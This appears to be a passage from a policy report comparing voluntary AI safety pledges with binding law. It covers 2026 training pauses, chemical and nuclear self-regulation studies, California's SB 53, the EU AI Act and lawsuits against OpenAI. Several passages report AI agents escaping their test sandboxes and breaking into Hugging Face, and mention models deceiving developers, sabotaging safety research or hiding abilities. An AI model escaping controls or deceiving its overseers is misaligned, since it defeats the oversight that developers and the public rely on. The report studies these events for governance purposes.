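Anthropic has continued smaller research projects, and will extend the delay in pre-training its next model if its safeguards are not ready in January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also testing a rule that it must wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make the next generation more capable.

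Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can see when training starts. But it also cites the best supporting evidence, a share prospectus filed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

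### What restraint cost and whether rivals gained

Advocates of binding law and defenders of voluntary commitments would both learn most from a case in which a company held back and measurably lost ground to competitors, but the public record contains few such cases.

| Case | Cost to the company | Sign that a rival gained | Official pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's April freeze | Staff time, with no figure | None reported | Came before the federal restrictions of the summer |
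| OpenAI's summer training pauses | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | None reported | Officials had made it delay GPT-5.6 |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Not stated | None reported | Export controls had led it to suspend two models |
| Astra's slowdown and limits | At least 25 days, and some use of its cyber features | None reported | Officials had made OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days; OpenAI said it hurt competitively | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September | OpenAI was asking Congress for a law |
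| GPT-6.1 Astra | Two and a half to seven weeks without the planned upgrade | Anthropic released two models on 9 November | White House accord signed in September |
| Anthropic's delayed run | At least six weeks | Too early to tell | Amodei was asking for a law |

Anthropic's releases do not show that it gained from OpenAI's caution, since it had presumably already trained and scheduled those models. OpenAI also kept selling during its second training pause. According to Gangwar, it launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week before the cancellation became public.

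The largest sacrifice either company has claimed came from an earlier decision. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. If he is right, Anthropic let rivals catch up for the sake of caution. But the estimate is his own, and he published it the same month Anthropic filed its prospectus.

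Investors do not seem to have punished either company severely. By mid-November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had postponed its public listing. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing on 19 November, after telling investors about its delay. Its shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay publicly, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is not good evidence that investors approved.

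### How defenders and critics read the cases

Defenders can point out that both companies gave up time in what Bloomberg calls a heated battle for business customers. OpenAI's second pause went beyond its published rules, and Anthropic's delay of its next model did not follow an accident. Some of the concern also appears to have been sincere. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that researchers at the labs were worried because the problem was more widespread than they had first thought.

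Critics reply that most of the pauses were short and the companies chose when to end them. OpenAI's two general training pauses totaled 25 days, and both followed incidents in which its models had already escaped their limits. Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic in August that "neither is stopping". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, argues that the AI industry should not police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race.

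All the cases in the table come from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes these two companies as dominating progress at the frontier. The cases are weak evidence of what a company in fourth or fifth place would do, because a leader can tolerate some delay more easily than a company that is trying to catch up.

Fear of the government is a plausible motive for the summer pauses. In the two months before late July, the Trump administration had restricted several frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Those delays were not voluntary, so they are not evidence of self-restraint, but both companies learned from them that officials could keep a model off the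 market without a new statute. Without being asked, OpenAI told the administration that it planned to delay Astra, perhaps partly to prevent a stricter response.

Fear of regulation explains the later cases less well. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. Amodei and OpenAI also asked for more regulation, which they would be unlikely to do if they feared it, unless they expected to write rules that suited them.

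Self-interest is harder to rule out, because a company whose models attack other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and worried staff. Pausing may then be the profitable choice even in a race, as it is in the two-company game when the penalty is large enough. The 2026 cases show that competition doesn't always stop companies from holding back, but they leave open whether a company would hold back when the danger fell mostly on other people. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

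### What leaders and staff said about acting alone

Despite these pauses, many people in the industry believe that one company cannot slow down alone. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single laboratory would change who led the field without giving society the wider deliberation it needed. It added that training runs are easy to hide and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in Quartz).

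On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter had 1,134 signatures at first, including those of Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* notes that the count soon reached 1,224 and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

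Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone. The quoted sentence in the letter makes a narrower claim about the whole frontier, which no company controls. It does not rule out one company slowing its own work.

In September, Amodei similarly distinguished between what Anthropic could do alone and what it could not (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He committed the company to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Common standards and limits on the speed of progress would require other companies in democratic countries to take part, and some forms of coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. The last step was coordination with authoritarian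 governments. He thought coordinated pacing could buy time for safety research without sacrificing commercial advantage.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Altman also promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

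Altman's reply is an example of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on others to match it. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this happens regularly, and that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. But Altman matched the part of the plan that slows development least. Neither his reply nor Musk's included a limit on how fast their companies would develop new models.

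### Belief and proof

The claim that one company cannot slow down combines two ideas: that the company would lose its business, and that slowing down would achieve little because rivals would carry on. Either can be true without the other, since a company could survive a pause that did nothing for public safety, or go bankrupt from one that made the public safer. Anthropic's statement in June was mostly about the second idea, which depends on how rivals respond, as in Gan's model of three laboratories.

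The events of 2026 count against the first idea only for short delays. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice and was still able to release a competitive model in November. Nobody has tested a year-long pause, during which a company could lose its best researchers, its customers and its funding. The summer pauses also don't clearly show what happens when one company acts alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back at around the same time.

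The people who say they cannot act alone know their businesses better than outsiders do, and more than 1,200 of them signed the letter. The belief that they cannot act alone also benefits them, because it excuses each company for continuing. Their agreement shows that the belief is common in the industry, but proving it correct would take published internal forecasts of what a long pause would cost, or evidence of what a company lost by attempting one.

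Anthropic's 14-day rule gives a rough indication of how far one company will go without a legal duty. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes. Fear of falling behind rivals may explain the difference, but Amodei also calls the 14-day wait a first step, and a company might start with a short trial even without competition.

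## Voluntary programmes and law in other industries

Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved in the summer of 2026 if it had made no promises, or if a statute had covered the same subjects. Most leading AI companies made similar promises at about the same time, so there are few comparable companies that made none. Older industries offer better comparisons. Some American chemical companies joined a voluntary safety programme and others did not, while federal law required both groups to report their toxic emissions every year. Economists have used those reports to estimate the programme's effect.

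### Responsible Care and its members

Public trust in chemical companies fell sharply in the 1980s, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged only in industries that the public and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

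King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no performance levels. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' safety frameworks have much the same design, since each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has respected them.

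King and Lenox saw two ways such a programme could fail. Companies with poor records might join to hide among better ones, and members might adopt the code on paper without making the effort to follow it. They thought it could also succeed without penalties if members shamed those that lagged behind, came to care more about safety or taught one another cheaper ways to cut pollution.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme's members, 130 firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

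Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other firms in their lines of business. The gap was small, about 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

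Responsible Care might still have helped the industry as a whole. King and Lenox estimate that non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by less than two. One interpretation they offer is that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it, in which case comparing members with non-members would hide part of the benefit. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

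### How selection can mislead

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so those that join may differ from those that don't. Suppose an industry has ten high-polluting plants that emit 100 tonnes a year each and ten low-polluting plants that emit 40. Eight of the high-polluting plants join a programme, but only two of the low-polluting ones do. The programme cuts each member's emissions by 10%.

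| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| High-polluting plants | 8 plants at 90 tonnes | 2 plants at 100 tonnes |
| Low-polluting plants | 2 plants at 36 tonnes | 8 plants at 40 tonnes |
| Average | 79.2 tonnes | 52 tonnes |

The average member emits 52% more than the average non-member, although the programme has reduced pollution at every plant that joined. Concluding from these averages that the programme increases pollution would be an error called selection bias.

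Comparing changes instead of levels would give the right answer here, but it can also mislead. Suppose the programme does nothing, and a new law makes all the high-polluting plants cut their emissions by 15%. The members' average then falls from 88 tonnes to 76, or 14%, while the non-members' average falls from 52 to 49, or 6%. The programme appears to work because the law affected its members more than the non-members.

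Many evaluations do not handle this problem well. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* reviews schemes that certify goods as environmentally friendly. It lists 37 relevant studies, of which only 14 used methods likely to produce credible results. Six of those 14 found a benefit. The same caution applies to AI companies' scores on the White House commitments.

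### Later estimates for pollution and accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for selection bias in the chemical industry's record. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used facts that make a company more likely to join Responsible Care but should not affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, if Dow comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. That pressure does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits, so any effect there should come through the programme.

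Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would offset about four years of reductions.

The size of this estimate is uncertain. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample. It found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of its analyses, and an increase of 7–9% in toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee in a few. The method also assumes that companies do not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. If Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and applied it in Louisiana, the comparison would no longer isolate the programme's effect. But neither version of the paper found that the programme reduced pollution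 on average.

The draft also contains a real case of the second error in the example above. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among Responsible Care members and 2.6% a year among non-members, so the programme would look very successful to anyone who considered only those trends.

Two estimates of the effect on accidents, by contrast, favour the programme, though they differ by a factor of more than four. Across 2,963 plants over the same years, the estimate that corrects for selection is that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. The other, which matches members with similar non-members, is 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

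The contrast may exist because an explosion damages the company's own property and makes the news, while a slow decline in emissions does neither. This would fit the AI cases of 2026, where several pauses followed break-ins that embarrassed the company responsible. An advocate who cites Responsible Care as proof that voluntary programmes fail has to leave out its accident record, which may be a closer parallel to AI safety than its emissions record.

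### What happened when auditors arrived

In 2002 the industry's defenders told the Duke Chronicle that the criticism was out of date, because a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and a new security programme included third-party verification. The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made independent certification compulsory from 2005 and required every member to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

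This change allowed economists to test whether outside verification made the programme more effective. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members' emissions before and after certification with those of non-members in the same years. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* applies a similar design to accidents at 1,460 facilities and also reports no significant effect.

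The auditors certified that the company had a management system for setting goals and measuring progress. They did not check a plant's emissions against any limit, so a plant with high emissions could pass if the system was in place. There was also less left to improve, because non-members already had to do much of what members had promised. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

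Certification has had better results elsewhere. Vidovic and colleagues describe two systematic studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, that found certified facilities cut emissions more than others. A third study found only a weak relationship. Auditors may help in some settings, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that adding them to a weak programme is not enough.

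### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency launched its first voluntary programme, 33/50, in 1991. It asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Unlike Responsible Care, it set numerical goals with deadlines, and the law already required companies to report the relevant emissions.

Some evaluations are favourable. The magazine Resources (2007) reviewed case studies of several voluntary programmes and found effects of between zero and 28%, or zero to 10% for energy-related programmes. The 28% must refer to 33/50, the only programme in the review outside energy and climate. Vidovic and colleagues list Khanna and Damon's 1999 study of 33/50 among those that found voluntary programmes quite effective.

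Other economists found no benefit, including Gamper-Rabindran in 2006 and Vidovic and Khanna in two papers. The programme's effect is hard to isolate partly because progress was measured from 1988, so cuts that companies made in the three years before the programme existed counted towards its goal. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* adds that mandatory rules under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, clearly drove some of the reductions. The companies' reported progress therefore reflected legal requirements as well as voluntary commitments.

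Researchers could not agree whether the promise had changed anything, even though it had a numerical target, a deadline and yearly data. Most AI commitments have none of these, so it is probably harder to tell from AI companies' progress reports whether their commitments have changed anything.

### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

The best-known success of self-regulation is in nuclear power, an industry with much greater potential for disaster. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspection teams include staff from other operators. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed history of the institute, concluded that it was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, as King and Lenox report.

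Rees saw several differences between the institute and Responsible Care. The institute had fewer members, and they competed less with one another because of economic regulation. It also had what he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice chose to show the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

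King and Lenox suggest that the institute may have worked because outside sanctions made it harder for members to cheat. On this reading, it is an example of a voluntary body that strengthens binding law, and a poor argument against having such law. Advocates of AI legislation and defenders of industry standards could both cite it.

The evidence for the institute's effect is weaker than its reputation suggests, however. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join a programme at the same time, so there are no non-members to compare with members. This makes the institute's effect hard to separate from that of new federal rules, better equipment or the fear that all operators felt after Three Mile Island. Rees's account explains how peer inspection could work, but it cannot provide an estimate of the effect like the one that exists for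 chemical plants.

### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked which companies follow through after promising to police their own compliance with the law. These companies were already under binding rules, so their promises supplemented regulation.

Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep the promise. This is a problem for voluntary programmes, because these facilities most need to change their behaviour. Toffel and Short found a similar division in outcomes in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. On average, self-policing facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less closely, but the evidence for these effects was strong only among facilities with clean records.

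Monitoring also made a difference. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky summarizes the 2010 study as finding that regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists" lead companies to follow through. Short told her that activists can also monitor companies. This gives some support to calls for better monitoring of AI companies before, or even without, heavy penalties. But Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement", and the officials who did the monitoring in their study could also punish companies.

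If companies with poor records are the least likely to keep voluntary promises, the good conduct of a few AI companies is weak evidence of how the rest will behave. Anthropic publishes its safety reports on time, for example, but that is little help in predicting what xAI will do.

### Conditions for success and the AI companies

A programme's design seems to matter more than its voluntary label. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 103 studies of 23 programmes, finds that programmes with stricter internal rules improve their members' environmental performance more. Earlier studies of single programmes were inconclusive, partly because they could not show what a different design would have done.

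Four conditions recur in the research: outside verification, sanctions, a small membership with a shared reputation, and a credible threat of regulation. The table compares two of the older programmes with the AI companies' position in late 2026.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Nuclear operators' institute | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | Mostly self-assessment | Inspections by the institute, with a regulator able to follow up | A few reviews by evaluators whom the companies admit |
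| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Referral to a regulator that could close a plant | None in the White House or Seoul texts |
| Few members, shared reputation | Well over 100 firms, one reputation | Few operators, one reputation | Few leaders, partly separate reputations |
| Threat of regulation | Fear of new rules | Regulator already in place | Real but unpredictable |

AI companies have made the most progress on verification, by admitting outside evaluators such as METR. But chemical certification showed that an audit's value depends on what the auditor checks. In Anthropic's roughly annual outside review, the reviewer checks whether the company follows its own procedures. A company with weak procedures could pass such a review, much as a chemical plant with high emissions could pass an audit of its management system.

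The AI companies do worst on sanctions, because their promises carry no penalties. Trade associations are badly placed to impose penalties because, as King and Lenox note, competition law often restricts what rivals may do to one another. King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" should impose them instead. The testing body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed would be more like the nuclear institute if it could pass bad results to an official with the power to stop a release.

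The effect of shared reputation is harder to judge. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) observes that the whole industry often bears the cost when companies fail to regulate themselves. Nuclear operators understood this, and Rees called his book about them *Hostages of Each Other*. A catastrophe caused by one AI company would probably bring strict rules for all of them. Smaller failures may instead benefit the company's rivals, because AI companies compete for customers and staff partly by claiming to be safer than one another. Those rivals would then have less reason to help the company improve.

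King and Lenox warn that an association motivated by reputation can protect its members' image by improving either their conduct or what people think of them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite work, based on the chemical industry association's formerly confidential documents, which argues that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. When AI companies cite their commitments to argue against a bill, legislators have reason to ask whether those commitments improve the companies' conduct or only their image.

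Elsewhere, governments have made the threat of regulation more explicit. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which companies certified as "clean" can in effect delay inspections and potential fines. They also note that regulators in Japan and Europe can use the threat of stricter rules to encourage companies to join voluntary programmes. A threat works best when companies know what would trigger it and how they could avoid it. The American administration restricted several frontier models in the summer of 2026 and then rejected a call for a slowdown, so companies would have had trouble predicting the reward for good conduct.

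### Where the comparison with AI is weak

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required plants to report their emissions to the government. They write that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of them, since nobody can measure the catastrophic risk a model creates the way one can measure a plant's arsenic emissions. Much of what is known about voluntary programmes therefore depends on mandatory reporting, which suggests that a law requiring only reporting could be worth having even for people who doubt the case for stricter rules.

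It is also hard to tell statistically whether a safety programme prevents rare disasters. Suppose a programme halves the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of going ten years without one rises from 82% to 90%. Ten quiet years would be likely either way, so they would provide almost no evidence about whether the programme worked. Similarly, King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because such rare events indicate little about how well a particular firm performs.

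The AI industry also differs in how much competition companies face and how far national law reaches. A chemical plant in Louisiana is subject to American law wherever its owner is based, and nuclear operators were partly shielded from competition. An AI developer abroad can serve customers over the internet, and anyone can copy a model whose weights are public. These differences could make voluntary promises harder to keep than they were for nuclear operators, and make a national law less effective than one that governs a power station.

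The largest gap is in the comparison, because members and non-members in the chemical studies were all subject to government regulation. The results indicate how much a voluntary promise added to the law, which for pollution was little or nothing. They do not measure how well a promise works in place of a law, or how much better a law would have done. Advocates of binding AI rules can cite the studies against relying on promises, but they need other evidence for their fourth premise, that a statute would remove the cause of the failure.

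### Binding rules without enough inspectors

Binding laws can also be poorly enforced. Between 1996 and 1998, inspectors checked fewer than 1% of the 122,226 large regulated facilities in the United States for all three of air, water and land pollution. Many more had a partial inspection, so the figure doesn't measure how many breaches officials caught. But a company that broke a binding rule had little reason to fear a full inspection.

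As in the two-company game described earlier, poor detection raises the fine needed to deter a breach. If only one breach in 100 is detected, the fine must exceed 100 times what the company gains from the breach. Few legislatures set penalties that high, and a court might refuse to impose one.

Three Mile Island supports the case for binding law less than the success of the nuclear institute suggests. The plant was already licensed and federally regulated when its reactor partly melted down, and binding rules did not prevent the accident. Operators and officials both changed their methods afterwards. Peer inspection added knowledge that the regulator lacked, backed by the regulator's power of enforcement. Officials enforcing a frontier AI statute would need to judge safety tests as well as a company's own researchers can, or have access to outsiders who can.

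## What binding AI rules and audited pledges have achieved so far

The first AI statutes allow a more direct test of the fourth premise, that binding law would remove the competitive reason for breaking a promise. The record is short and contains more allegations than rulings, because the European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025 and California's law in January 2026. Companies have also signed new voluntary pledges, one of which includes outside audits, and some defenders see these pledges as a better remedy than a statute.

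### Duties, enforcers and penalties

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a safety report with each new model, report critical incidents | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
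| Enforcer | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |

California's law applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with less revenue must still publish a shorter report with each frontier model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on penalties mentions only large developers.

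The legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. It did not base the law on the argument that promises fail under competition, and it mentioned competition in the findings only as something that transparency can advance.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies regardless of what their own frameworks say. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet those duties. Meta declined to sign it, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both, and a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. Like the American nuclear operators' institute, the Code is a voluntary arrangement backed by a regulator.

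### How a company can loosen its own legal duty

SB 53 requires each large developer to have a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with "a justification for that modification". Nobody has to approve the change, and the law does not rule out any reason for it.

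Suppose company A promises a month of testing before each release and company B promises a week. Under SB 53, A breaks the law and risks a fine if it tests for only three weeks, while B can comply by testing for one. A can then comply by rewriting its framework to require one week and explaining that its rival does no more. In the two-company game, a fine worked because both companies faced it for dropping the same safeguard. Under SB 53, the more careful company can be fined for more, so it has a reason to promise less.

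The 30-day rule also leaves unclear whether a change to a company's framework takes effect when the company makes it or when it publishes it. A company might argue for the earlier date, which would let it release a model under terms nobody outside the company has read. A stricter reading is that the old version binds the company until the new one is published, because the law requires compliance with a published framework.

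These rules would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026, even if the pledge had been part of its legal framework, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons the same day. They might have made more difference to Google DeepMind and xAI, which weakened their frameworks in 2025 without clearly explaining why. Both would now have to publish a justification for any material change to a framework the law covers. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a company cannot abandon a safeguard and keep advertising it.

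Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) outlines a draft with a section on independent audits, which the final law lacks. An analysis by the California Legislature lists other changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies now send their assessments of the risks from internal use to a state office in confidence, whereas an earlier version would have made them public. The Governor had vetoed a previous AI safety bill, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that he signed this one only after legislators had softened it to overcome industry opposition. Advocates who want binding law to remedy weak voluntary commitments therefore have to account for the same companies' influence on the law.

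### What the fines would cost

Anthropic put its annualized revenue at more than $47 billion in May 2026. That is about $89,000 a minute, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals roughly 11 minutes of revenue. At that rate, an EU fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.4 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The EU calculates its fines from the previous financial year's revenue, so the maximum for a company growing this fast would be lower.

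Suppose a company of that size skips a safeguard and releases a model a week early, which raises its revenue for the week by 1%, or about $9 million. A single $1 million fine would not deter it even if regulators were certain to find out, but a $1.4 billion fine would as long as the chance of having to pay was above about 0.6%.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two laws in some ways. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and California could seek a separate penalty for each violation, though the law does not define how to count violations. A company found to have broken its own safety rules could also lose customers. But a legislature that wants the fine itself to change a leading company's decisions would need a fine closer to the European amount.

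### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, which OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February, as High in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's own framework called for extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

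OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

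Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was clear. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

OpenAI's defence is stronger if the safety report only explained what the framework already meant. If the report added a condition, OpenAI had changed the framework and would have needed to publish the new version with a justification. Good faith might not protect OpenAI, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

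Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project could not take the question to court itself. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty over the release appears to have followed. As in the dispute over OpenAI's bug bounty programme, vague wording let both sides claim to be right. SB 53 allows a judge to settle such a dispute, but only if the Attorney General sues.

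### The incident that the law did not cover

The July break-in at Hugging Face showed a different weakness. According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state, because the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion applies to only one category of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls and thereby shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such an incident does not count if it happens during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability and had not asked the models to leave the test environment. A regulator could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to prove deception and a materially greater risk of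 catastrophe. The other categories all require actual harm, at minimum an injury. The legislature added that requirement to some of them when it softened the bill.

The public still learned of the attack because Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI then traced it to its own models and said so. But KQED notes that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others does not mean they have had no similar incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but thought more work remained.

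In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These proposals would come closer than the existing law to covering what happened in July.

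### Suing over misleading promises

Governments can also use consumer protection law against companies that break voluntary promises. A company that tells the public it tests its models in secure conditions, but doesn't, may have misled its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring such cases nationally, and state attorneys general can bring them under state law, without needing an AI statute.

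In August, soon after the break-in, a group of state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, City & State PA (2026) reported. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT's effects on users, alleging among other things that the company falsely assured people the product was safe.

California brought the most important case on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which both predate SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its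 agents had already escaped.

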